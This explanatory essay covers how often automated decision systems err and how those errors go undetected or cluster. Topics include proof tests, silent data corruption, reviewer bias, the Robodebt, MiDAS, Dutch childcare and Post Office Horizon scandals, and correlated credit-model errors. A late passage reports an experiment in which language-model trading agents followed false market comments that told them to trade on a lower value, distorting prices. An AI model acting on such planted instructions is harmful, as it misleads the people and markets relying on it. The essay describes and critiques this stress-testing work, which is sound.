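Engineers who design industrial safety equipment have long worked with undetected failures. An emergency shutdown valve may sit idle for years, and if it jams, nobody notices until a test or an emergency. Part 6 of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), gives guidance on calculating the probability of hardware failure and the share of failures that automatic diagnostics reveal. Engineers use periodic proof tests to look for "dangerous undetected" failures, which would disable the protection and which the diagnostics miss.

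If such failures occur at a rate λ and proof tests take place at intervals of T, a failure lasts T/2 on average before a test finds it. The average probability that the valve will not work when needed is therefore about λT/2, or 0.005 for a valve that fails once a century on average and has a yearly test. Halving the interval halves this probability, just as doubling the number of audits halves the expected number of wrong cases.

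The target can also determine how often to test. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* explains that IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industry, bases proof test frequency on this calculation. An operator of an automated decision system could likewise calculate the number of daily audits from a harm limit.

Proof tests have blind spots too. The usual formula assumes that they reveal every dangerous undetected failure, which is rarely true, according to *Safety*, an Automation.com guide to these calculations. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* splits the failures into a share C that the test can reveal and a share 1 − C that it cannot. The second share builds up over the equipment's whole lifetime, which gives an average failure probability of:

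CλT/2 + (1 − C)λ × lifetime/2

If the yearly test reveals 90% of the valve's failures and the valve stays in service for 20 years, the probability rises from 0.005 to 0.0145. Monthly tests only lower it to 0.0104. The standard's second safety level requires a probability below 0.01, so more frequent testing alone could not bring this valve to that level. It would need a test that reveals more failures, a shorter service life or a lower failure rate.

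Failure mode and effects analysis, which manufacturers use to find weaknesses in a design, handles detectability less precisely. A team lists the ways a product could fail and rates each for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10. The team then multiplies the three ratings to get a "risk priority number".

Critics object that such ratings only rank failures. A rating of 8 is worse than a rating of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying ratings gives a number with no clear meaning. A check that catches half of all errors lets through 50 times as many as one that catches 99%, yet a team might rate the difficulty of detection at 8 for the first and 3 for the second. Multiplication can also put failures in the wrong order. A possibly fatal failure with ratings of 10, 2 and 5 scores 100, while a nuisance with ratings of 4, 6 and 5 scores 120. In 2019 the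 American and German car industry associations replaced the risk priority number in their joint handbook with a system of action priorities. Multiplying an error rate by 1 − d avoids the objection because both are probabilities, though someone has to estimate them.

### Errors that raise no alarm in large computer fleets

Rare errors that raise no alarm have been measured in computer processors. A slightly defective chip can get a calculation wrong while the rest of the machine looks normal. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

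*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) reported that Facebook, now Meta, had found hundreds of defective processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. One processor core calculated 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly but always returned 0 instead of about 156 for 1.1 to the power of 53. As a result, the software treated some files as empty and skipped them, so they were missing from a database. The machine's logs recorded no error. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines at Google.

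Later counts are similar. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about 5,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres had defects that manufacturers' tests had missed, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 in every million corrupted data silently. In tests of processors already known to be faulty, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days, so a few minutes of factory testing would easily miss such a chip.

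Mitra and colleagues also recorded which check found each defective machine on one server platform. Testing before the machines went into use found 12%, later testing found 29%, analysis of crashes and other suspicious events found 49%, and checks inside important software services found 10%. These shares leave out defective machines that no check had found, so they can be used to compare the checks but not to calculate d. Google's engineers describe their count of chips that silently corrupt data as a lower bound.

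Meta's testing shows how both the interval between tests and the tests' blind spots can leave faults undetected. Meta (2022) ran long tests when machines were out of service, about once every 180 days for each machine, and very short tests alongside normal work. The short tests found 70% of the faults within 15 days, while the long tests took about six months to find the same faults. Another 23% showed up only in the long tests and 7% only in the short ones, so dropping either kind would have left some faults undetected. Meta (2025) later reported cutting the interval between long tests to 45 to 60 days. For a fault that those tests can detect, this reduces the average time to discovery from about 90 days to less than 30.

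Standard tests do even worse on the graphics processors that train AI models. Zheng, Wang and colleagues studied 23 defective processors from the clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in *SDCs in the Wild* (2026). In their experience, the usual synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective devices because the errors depend heavily on the data being processed. When they reran the work that had first raised suspicion, some processors made an error every time, and others as rarely as once in 100 million runs. Only 25% of the faults appeared in testing before the processors went into use, and 40% appeared about a year afterwards.

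ByteDance's engineers therefore look for faults by repeating the real training work with the same data and comparing the results from different processors. The equivalent for automated decisions is to audit real cases. A system can keep answering a fixed set of test questions correctly while a fault affects a type of case the set doesn't include.

### How well people catch rare errors

Many plans for high-stakes automation rely on a person to review the system's output. But reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, and they tend to accept what an automated system suggests.

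Psychologists call the first of these the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous images. Taking a majority vote of seven students slightly raised the miss rate, because a majority improves on individuals only if the typical individual is right more often than wrong.

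Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling platform. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images they had to label. The platform mixed in other images with known answers and told users whether they had labelled those correctly. When 20% of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. Raising the share to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. Asking users for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also helped. Majority votes of nine users missed 28% of cancerous cells, while averages of nine probability estimates, statistically corrected for the users' bias, missed about 9%.

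An operator could copy this design by planting known errors among the cases it gives reviewers. Reviewers would then see errors more often, and the operator would learn what share of the planted errors they catch. The result may not carry over fully, since planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones. It is also unclear how much the miss rate grows when errors are rarer than the 10% in the student experiment, which is 100 times the error rate of a system with three nines.

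If people catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves, part of the improvement is lost. For example, reviewers might catch 90% of errors when one case in 100 is wrong, but only 50% when one in 1,000 is wrong. The system would make a tenth as many errors, but undetected errors would fall only by half, from 1,000 to 500 per million cases.

Cook argues in *The valley of medium reliability* that a more reliable system can be more dangerous, because people stop preparing for its failures. His examples include satellite navigation, which became dangerous once it was good enough for drivers to trust it when they shouldn't. Reviewers' missed errors alone can make a more reliable system more dangerous only if the reviewers were very good to begin with. For a tenfold drop in errors to leave more errors undetected, the share that reviewers miss has to rise more than tenfold, which is impossible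 if they already miss one in ten. Most of the miss rates measured in these experiments are well above one in ten. Cook's argument is stronger when people give up other precautions, such as a backup system, or start using the more reliable system for more dangerous work.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion, can make people much less accurate when the suggestion is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

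If auditors recognised errors at those rates, the 1,000 wrong cases in the audit example would become about 5,000 with the least experienced readers and 2,200 with the most experienced. The experiment measured how radiologists respond to wrong advice, not how often a real product gives it. Almost a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, so the experiment also can't show how people behave when wrong advice is rare.

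Other studies have found similar effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy below its level without AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study that found automation bias among doctors who used a large language model. Training may greatly reduce this bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written cases and found that the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower among those with more training, though the size of that difference is very uncertain with so few residents.

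The evidence from real clinics is less clear. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. Their clinical notes were practically indistinguishable from those of the other specialists, which suggests they didn't simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught its errors, though, and a doctor who mostly ignores a chatbot is in a different position from an auditor who must approve or reject its decisions.

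Auditors are less prone to automation bias if they decide each case before seeing the system's answer. Redoing the work also helps them notice omissions. They review fewer cases this way, but catching a larger share of errors can make up for that, because the expected number of wrong cases before a fault is found depends on the product mr. If quick reviews of 100 cases a day catch 20% of errors and full reviews of 30 cases a day catch 80%, the full reviews find a fault after about 4,200 wrong cases on average, compared with 5,000 for the quick reviews.

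## What happened when one system decided many cases wrongly?

In four well-documented cases, a public body relied on one automated system or one rigid rule and wrongly told thousands of people that they owed money. Governments in Australia and Michigan made almost the same arithmetic mistake. The Dutch tax authority applied an extremely harsh repayment rule, and the British Post Office trusted faulty accounting software.

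### Averaged incomes in Australia and Michigan

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the Robodebt scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Some of these dated back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, while the tax office's figures covered a whole year. To compare the two, the department divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

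Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200. She correctly reports no income and receives A$600. The department then averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle her to only A$200. It demands that she repay A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, a total of A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

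Both of the student's records are accurate, and the error comes entirely from the rule that compares them. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same pay all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the royal commission on the scheme, points out that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady pay. Averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. People who claim benefits have often worked for only part of a year, so the method was least reliable for the people whose debts it calculated.

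The government planned to apply the Robodebt scheme to more than 850,000 cases and collect over A$1 billion, according to LSJ, an Australian law magazine. Instead it had to refund about 430,000 debts, worth more than A$720 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the government reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaged income. Some people with these debts may have been overpaid, but an averaged income could not prove it.

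Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit that a US federal appeals court ruled on in 2019, claimants alleged that MiDAS spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks and then lost the job would therefore seem to have earned money while claiming benefits. The system sent such people a questionnaire and, according to the lawsuit, could treat not replying within ten days as fraud. The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment.

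MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by mid-2015, and a state review of some of them found that 93% of those reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency has acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people while the system ran without human backup, Government Technology reports.

The 93% is the share of accusations that were wrong, which differs from the error rate p. If MiDAS had checked a million claims and made 20,000 false accusations, those accusations would amount to an error rate of only 2%.

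Staff had played some part in about 28,000 further fraud findings. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff clearly let many false accusations through, but the gap between this rate and the 93% for fully automated findings doesn't measure what human review achieved, because the two sets of cases may have differed.

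### An all-or-nothing rule in the Netherlands

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority settles the amount afterwards. For years the authority read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who received €10,000 and could prove all but €100 of her own contribution to the fees might have to repay all of it. Many families couldn't pay, and officials denied payment plans to those they considered to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

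In 2014 the authority also stopped payments to about 300 families as a group because it suspected the childminding agency they used. Separately, it used a self-learning risk model, with nationality as one indicator, to choose applications for extra checks. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

Parents and their lawyers challenged the decisions early on, and the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the 300 families in 2017. But the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. A parliamentary committee then blamed ministers, officials, legislators and judges in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), and the government resigned in January 2021.

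By 2025 the state had recognised around 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, so the minimum payments alone come to about €1.2 billion. Additional compensation, debt relief and administration have taken the total much higher.

### Rare accounting errors at the Post Office

In about September 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees already knew Horizon could show losses that didn't exist. Postmasters, who run branches under contract, began to complain almost as soon as it arrived. The Post Office still held them liable for the losses Horizon showed and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

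One such bug came to light in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015. According to a 2019 High Court judgment, a postmistress received £8,000 in cash and pressed Enter several times when her screen did not respond. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the branch seemed to have lost £24,000 that had never existed. Fujitsu found 112 similar cases over five years. In a network of about 11,500 branches, that is roughly one in every 6,000 monthly branch accounts, although Horizon had other bugs too.

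A system can be highly reliable and still be the most likely cause of a shortfall. Suppose 10,000 branches settle their accounts every month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account in 1,000. That makes 120 false shortfalls a year. If staff steal from 40 accounts a year, software causes three-quarters of the apparent thefts, even though it gets 99.9% of accounts right. A prosecutor therefore needs to know how common false shortfalls are compared with thefts, and can't learn that from Horizon's reliability on ordinary transactions.

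The inquiry estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. Parliament passed a law in 2024 to quash such convictions, and The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that 611 had been quashed under it.

### The four cases compared

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
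|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated task | Calculating benefit debts | Deciding whether claimants had committed fraud | Choosing applications for checks | Keeping branch accounts |
| Number of cases | About 430,000 debts refunded | 53,633 fraud findings | About 40,000 recognised victims | About 1,000 convictions and over 14,000 people compensated |
| Shared fault | Annual income spread over every fortnight | Quarterly income spread over every week; silence treated as fraud | Full repayment for small gaps in proof | Bugs that created false shortfalls |
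| Share found wrong | All debts based on averaging set to zero | 93% of the automated findings reviewed | No reliable overall figure | No reliable overall figure |
| Time before the fault was accepted | Over 4 years | 22 months until full automation ended; about 3 years until the error rate was published | At least 5 years | About 20 years |
| First to notice | Government lawyers, before launch | Accused claimants and their lawyers | Parents and their lawyers | Fujitsu employees, before launch |
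| Why complaints failed | Officials carried on despite tribunal defeats | Inadequate notices prevented timely appeals | Courts upheld the rule | The Post Office insisted that its data were accurate |
| Cost of repair so far | About A$1.3 billion paid or agreed | $20 million settlement, plus refunds | Over €1 billion | About £1.73 billion |

The Australian total includes the refunds, almost A$112 million in compensation from a first class action, and a further A$475 million that the government agreed to pay in September 2025. It excludes the debts that the government cancelled before anyone had paid them, but still exceeds the A$1 billion that the scheme was supposed to collect.

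Michigan agreed to its settlement in 2022. It has also had to replace the software, and Bridge Michigan reports a $78 million contract with the consultancy Deloitte for that work.

The British figure runs to the end of September 2026 and comes from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. It excludes legal costs, which Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* puts at hundreds of millions of pounds. Taxpayers have paid most of the bill so far. Fujitsu had contributed nothing to compensation by early August 2026, according to The Justice Gap.

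Machine learning played little part in most of these cases. Robodebt relied on simple division, MiDAS applied programmed rules, and Horizon was ordinary accounting software. The Dutch risk model did learn from data, but it only chose whom to check, and officials and judges enforced the repayment rule. Courts have barely begun to examine harm from learned models, for instance in lawsuits over AI hiring tools.

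People also made choices that no software required. Before Robodebt started, government lawyers had warned that income averaging was inconsistent with Australian law. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, found it remarkable how little interest officials seemed to have in the scheme's legality, according to the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In Britain, the inquiry concluded that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Its judgement of individual conduct will come later. In July 2026 the chair, Sir Wyn Williams, was still some months from finishing the five remaining volumes, according to *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*.

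### How the burden of proof hid errors

In all four cases, the people affected had to show that the decision was wrong. They had to receive a notice, understand it, still have the evidence, reply in time and persuade whoever handled the dispute. If each of these five steps has a 70% chance of success, the process corrects only about 17% of wrong decisions. When a check catches so few errors, the system's error rate must be almost as low as it would need to be with no check.

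Michigan's appeals process worked well for people who used it. Reviewers upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to properly notify the people it accused, which kept them from appealing in time. If only one in ten wrongly accused people had appealed and 92% of those appeals had succeeded, the process would have corrected about 9% of the false accusations.

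In Australia, people sometimes needed payslips from several years earlier to answer the department's letters. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how disability, disadvantage or distress prevented some people from answering at all. When someone didn't provide the missing income details, the department could use the average instead. The faulty calculation was therefore most likely to affect the people least able to respond.

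Dutch parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the courts applied the same all-or-nothing rule as the tax authority, so their review could not correct the errors that rule caused. A parent with a small gap in her records would lose however carefully the judge read the file.

The Post Office's approach also led people to pay false shortfalls and admit to crimes, so the records alone seemed to prove their guilt. Many postmasters accepted liability and paid. The inquiry found it very likely that prosecutors charged many people with both theft and false accounting. Williams had little doubt that defence lawyers advised many of them to plead guilty to false accounting, which carried a much lower risk of immediate imprisonment.

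An error rate based on failed prosecutions would also have been badly misleading. The inquiry counted 50 to 60 people who were prosecuted but not convicted, compared with about 1,000 convictions. By that measure, about one prosecution in 20 would have appeared mistaken.

### Which mattered more, the shared fault or the delay?

A rough way to separate the two is to estimate how much harm each system would have done if someone had stopped it after three months. The figures below assume that wrong decisions arrived at an even pace, which they didn't, so they indicate only the order of magnitude. The rows show different kinds of harm.

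| System | Recorded total | Approximate period | Total after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 430,000 debts | 53 months | 24,000 |
| MiDAS | 20,000 false accusations | 22 months | 2,700 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 40,000 parents | 15 years | 670 |
| Horizon | 1,000 convictions | 14 years | 18 |

Robodebt would have been a serious failure even with a quick response, because it applied one wrong rule to a very large group at once. That shared fault made the harm build up quickly, and the delay in stopping it then multiplied the harm by about 18. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019. If debts were raised at an even pace, about two-thirds of them would fall in those last three years.

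The shared fault mattered most in Michigan, where the delay was shortest and nearly every automated accusation that the state reviewed was wrong. It was also the easiest fault to catch, and auditing even a handful of cases a month would have been enough. If 93% of accusations are wrong, a reviewer who correctly judges five random cases has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding no error.

Delay mattered much more in the Horizon case. Its bugs affected a few branches at a time, and a prompt investigation could have corrected them before they ruined anyone. The most damaging shared fault was the Post Office's presumption that Horizon was right, which led it to refuse to investigate unrelated bugs in branches across the country.

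Delay also accounts for more of the harm in the Dutch case, though the rule was so severe that applying it even briefly would have left some families with crushing debts. More families fell into such debt each year that the courts upheld the rule.

In all four systems, people noticed the problem early, but it took years to get somebody with authority to accept it and act. In the audit calculation, this delay is the time needed to stop a system after the evidence is in, and extra audits do not shorten it. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia notes, but the scheme continued. A few hundred more such findings might not have stopped it.

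An agency that shut down its system after every complaint would rarely be able to run it, and some complaints could be false. Michigan, for example, confirmed 52.5% of the staff-assisted fraud findings it reviewed in early 2017. An agency could instead decide in advance to suspend automated decisions if independent reviewers overturned more than a set share of a random sample, such as one in ten. The sample needs to be random because the people who appeal are not typical of everyone affected and do not always win.

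### Why known scandals are a biased sample

These four cases became famous because the harm was large and somebody eventually proved it. Operators fix many faults within hours, and those rarely lead to a public inquiry. Other faults may never be discovered. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often automated systems fail or how long a typical fault lasts.

Some Post Office branches used an earlier program, called Capture, between 1992 and 2000. The advisory firm Kroll concluded in 2024 that Capture was also likely to have been faulty, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*. By then, branches had stopped using it more than two decades earlier, and investigators had reason to look because of Horizon. The government has since ordered an investigation into other software from before Horizon.

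All four systems also made errors that their victims could hardly miss, because each victim received a demand for money or an accusation. People who get less than they are owed may never find out, like the British pensioners whose underpayments built up for years. A collection of scandals will contain too few such errors, and noticing them, the first step of the process, may take the longest.

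## What did correlated model errors do in finance?

Banks have spent decades estimating how often loans will default together. Their methods use an average default rate to estimate the losses in a very bad year, which is the same calculation a harm limit requires. In 2007 and 2008, some of these estimates were badly wrong.

### One shared factor and each loan's own luck

In 1987 Oldrich Vasicek, a mathematician at the credit-analysis firm KMV, worked out how losses vary on a large pool of loans. His model gives each borrower a hidden score for the year, and the borrower defaults if the score is too low. The score has two parts:

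X = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Z

M is the common factor, such as the state of the economy, and is the same for every borrower. Z is the borrower's own luck and varies between borrowers. Both follow the standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The latent correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two borrowers' hidden scores, not between their defaults.

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. A borrower with default probability p defaults if X is below Φ⁻¹(p), which is −3.09 when p is 0.1%. Once the year's value of M is known, the borrower defaults if Z is below [Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ · M]/√(1 − ρ). Only individual luck remains, so defaults are independent, and the share of borrowers who default in a large pool is almost exactly Φ of that threshold.

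A bad year is one with a low M. Only one year in 1,000 has an M below −3.09. For any level α, such as 99.9%, substituting −Φ⁻¹(α) for M gives the share of defaults that a year exceeds with probability 1 − α:

Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ · Φ⁻¹(α))/√(1 − ρ)]

The same formula works for automated decisions if we count a wrong decision as a default. M then stands for whatever all the year's cases share, such as a software version or a data source, and Z for what is specific to each case. With an error rate of 0.1% and a latent correlation of 0.1, the expression in brackets is (−3.09 + 0.316 × 3.09)/0.949, or −2.23, and Φ(−2.23) is 1.3%. A system that handles a million cases a year would therefore make more than 13,000 errors in one year out of 1,000.

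Running the formula backwards gives the required error rate. To keep the one-in-1,000 level at 0.11%, or 1,100 errors, the long-run error rate has to be about 0.005%, roughly 19 times lower:

| Latent correlation | Errors exceeded one year in 1,000, at an error rate of 0.001 | Required error rate, limit of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 2,600 | 0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 6,900 | 0.00012 |
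| 0.1 | 13,000 | 0.00005 |
| 0.2 | 28,000 | 0.00002 |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 0.000007 |

This formula uses the latent correlation, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between the errors themselves. At an error rate of 0.001, a latent correlation of 0.1 produces an error correlation of only about 0.0018. An analyst who measured 0.0018 from a record of right and wrong decisions and used it as the latent correlation would predict about 1,500 errors in the one-in-1,000 year instead of 13,000.

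The 19-fold figure also depends on the latent correlation staying at 0.1 as the error rate falls. Under that assumption, clusters of errors shrink as the system improves. The correlation between errors drops from 0.0018 to about 0.0002, and a given error shares its year with an average of about 240 other errors, down from about 2,800. If engineers instead fix bugs one at a time, the clusters may not shrink, and the required error rate could be much lower than the one in the table.

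### How the Gaussian copula rated mortgage securities

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a security that pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after every tranche below it has been wiped out. This let banks create securities with the top rating, AAA, from much riskier assets. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) cites an estimate that about 60% of structured securities like these worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

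The safety of a senior tranche depends on how often many assets default together. In *On Default Correlation* (2000), David Li proposed estimating this with a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. The Gaussian copula uses correlated normal variables to do this, and Vasicek's model is its simplest form, with a single common factor. An agency such as Standard & Poor's would estimate each asset's default probability, assume a set of correlations, simulate the pool many times and count how often losses reached each tranche.

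The following example applies Vasicek's model to a large pool of loans. Each loan has a 5% chance of default, and each default loses half the money lent. The columns show the chance of any loss for three tranches, which start to lose money when the whole pool has lost 3%, 6% or 15% of its value:

| Latent correlation | Low tranche (from 3%) | Middle tranche (from 6%) | Senior tranche (from 15%) |
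|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28% | 1.3% | 0.00002% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 4.7% | 0.014% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 9.2% | 0.43% |
| 0.3 | 27% | 11% | 1.4% |

If the true latent correlation is 0.2 and the agency assumes 0.1, its estimate is about right for the low tranche, half the true value for the middle tranche, and one-thirtieth of the true value for the senior tranche. The expected loss on the whole pool is 2.5% in every row, so someone who checked only the average would not notice the mistake.

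Coval, Jurek and Stafford found that repackaging tranches magnifies such small mistakes again. Many CDOs held middle tranches of mortgage securities instead of mortgages. Pooling thousands of mortgages had already averaged out the luck of individual borrowers, so the middle tranches depended mainly on the housing market. If that market was national, the tranches would lose money in the same years, and pooling them again would add hardly any protection.

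Analysts also got the default probability wrong. In the example, with a latent correlation of 0.1, a loss on the senior tranche is about 46 times more likely if the true default probability is 10% instead of 5%. If the true correlation is also 0.2, the loss is about 240 times more likely. The records behind both inputs came largely from years without a nationwide fall in house prices, so analysts had very little data from periods when M was low.

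Standard & Poor's put the chance that an AAA-rated CDO would default within five years at 0.12%, according to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). About 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the forecast. One crisis can't disprove a long-run average of 0.12%, because defaults on this scale would fit that average if they happened about once every 1,200 years. But no rating agency had nearly enough data to support such a claim.

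An operator makes the same kind of claim when they multiply a small error rate by an assumed correlation and promise one bad year in 1,000.

### How similar funds lost money together in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered sudden, heavy losses. Khandani and Lo (2007) didn't have the funds' trading records, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the kind such funds used. It bought shares that had done badly the day before and bet against those that had done well. The strategy lost 6.85% in total from 7 to 9 August, then made 5.92% on 10 August. Funds of this kind often borrowed heavily. With $8 of positions for every $1 of its own capital, a fund following the strategy would have lost about a quarter of its capital in three days.

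Khandani and Lo argue that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. This pushed down the price of shares that similar funds also owned. Those funds then lost money, sold some of their own holdings to reduce risk, and pushed prices down further. Funds also bought back shares they had bet against, which raised the prices of those shares and led to more losses and more buying.

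Borrowing strengthened this loop. Suppose a fund has $100 million of capital and $800 million of shares, and prices fall by 1%. The fund loses $8 million, which leaves $92 million of capital and $792 million of shares. To get back to $8 of shares per $1 of capital, it has to sell $56 million of shares, or about 7% of its holdings. If ten similar funds do this at once, they sell $560 million of the same shares into a falling market.

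The rebound on 10 August fits this explanation, because prices driven down by forced selling should recover when the selling stops. The rebound also suggests that the funds' models weren't necessarily wrong about what the shares were worth. The funds lost money at the same time because they held similar positions and reacted to losses in the same way. Still, Khandani and Lo inferred the forced selling from price patterns and could not identify the fund that began it.

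A fixed correlation would describe this episode poorly, because funds with similar holdings might look only moderately correlated in calm months, when each trades for its own reasons, and much more correlated once they are all selling. Correlations estimated in calm periods would therefore be too low for the days with the largest losses.

### What happens when AI models do the trading?

Funds that use similar language models could make similar trades even if nobody forces them to sell. Ross and colleagues looked for such similarity in the trading experiment mentioned earlier. Their 64 scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, its recent price trend, its volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario. The part of each trade that the gap between price and value did not explain had a variance of 0.021 for a single model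 and at least 0.010 for an average of many models. Ross and colleagues call this minimum the risk floor.

The remainders were more strongly correlated between models that scored higher on tests of general ability. It made no significant difference whether the same company had made both models, so buying from several suppliers might not help much. The evidence for this is thin, though, because the 21 pairs compared came from only seven models and so are not independent. The remainders are also not necessarily errors. As the researchers acknowledge, two models that both react sensibly to a price trend will have correlated remainders.

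Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single asset. They set its true value at 100, raised it to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and cut it to 90 after two-thirds. In each run, copies of one language model traded alongside "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. The researchers measured tracking error, the average distance between the market price and the true value.

When the information was accurate, prices improved as language models replaced noise traders. Tracking error fell steadily, and in markets without noise traders it was between about 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. The models' agreement helped in this case because they agreed on roughly the right value.

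The result reversed when the researchers gave every agent false information. In each round, the agents received eight market comments, all with the false claim that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower estimate. In markets made up only of language models, tracking error reached five to seven times the baseline. Every order had moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Claude Haiku's and 42% of Claude Sonnet's did so when the comments were false.

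Adding traders doesn't correct an error that they all share. If everyone believes an asset worth 100 is worth 78, its price will settle near 78 whether there are ten traders or 10,000. Noise traders know nothing about the asset, but their errors differ and so can partly cancel out.

The simulation supports a narrower conclusion than readers might draw from its headline figure. It had one asset, with only five runs per condition when the information was accurate and three when it was false. Each market used copies of a single model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of models would have done better. The false comments also told the agents what to do, so the runs that used them mainly tested obedience to bad information. Human traders who believed the same eight comments might have done just as badly, but the experiment had no human group. In a real market, someone who doubted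 the comments could have made money by betting against them.

The most useful lesson for automated decisions is that a thousand different models can make the same mistake if they all use the same wrong income figure. An operator who diversifies the models but not the data therefore removes only part of M.

### What supervisors ask of banks

Bank supervisors deal with correlated loan losses by requiring capital, money from shareholders that can absorb a loss. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, built Vasicek's formula into its rules for banks that use their own risk estimates. The rules set α at 99.9% and prescribe the latent correlation, which is 0.15 for home mortgages.

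Suppose a bank has a large pool of mortgages, each with a 1% chance of default in a year, and loses 20% of the loan whenever a borrower defaults. In an average year it loses 0.2% of the money it has lent. The formula gives a default rate of 11% in the one-in-1,000 year, so the bank would lose 2.2%. It is supposed to cover the 0.2% from its ordinary income and hold capital for the other 2%.

A benefits agency could hold a similar reserve. In the example with a latent correlation of 0.1, it would expect 1,000 errors a year and prepare for 13,000. If each error costs $1,000 to correct, the agency would need $12 million beyond its normal budget of $1 million, and enough appeals staff to make the corrections in time.

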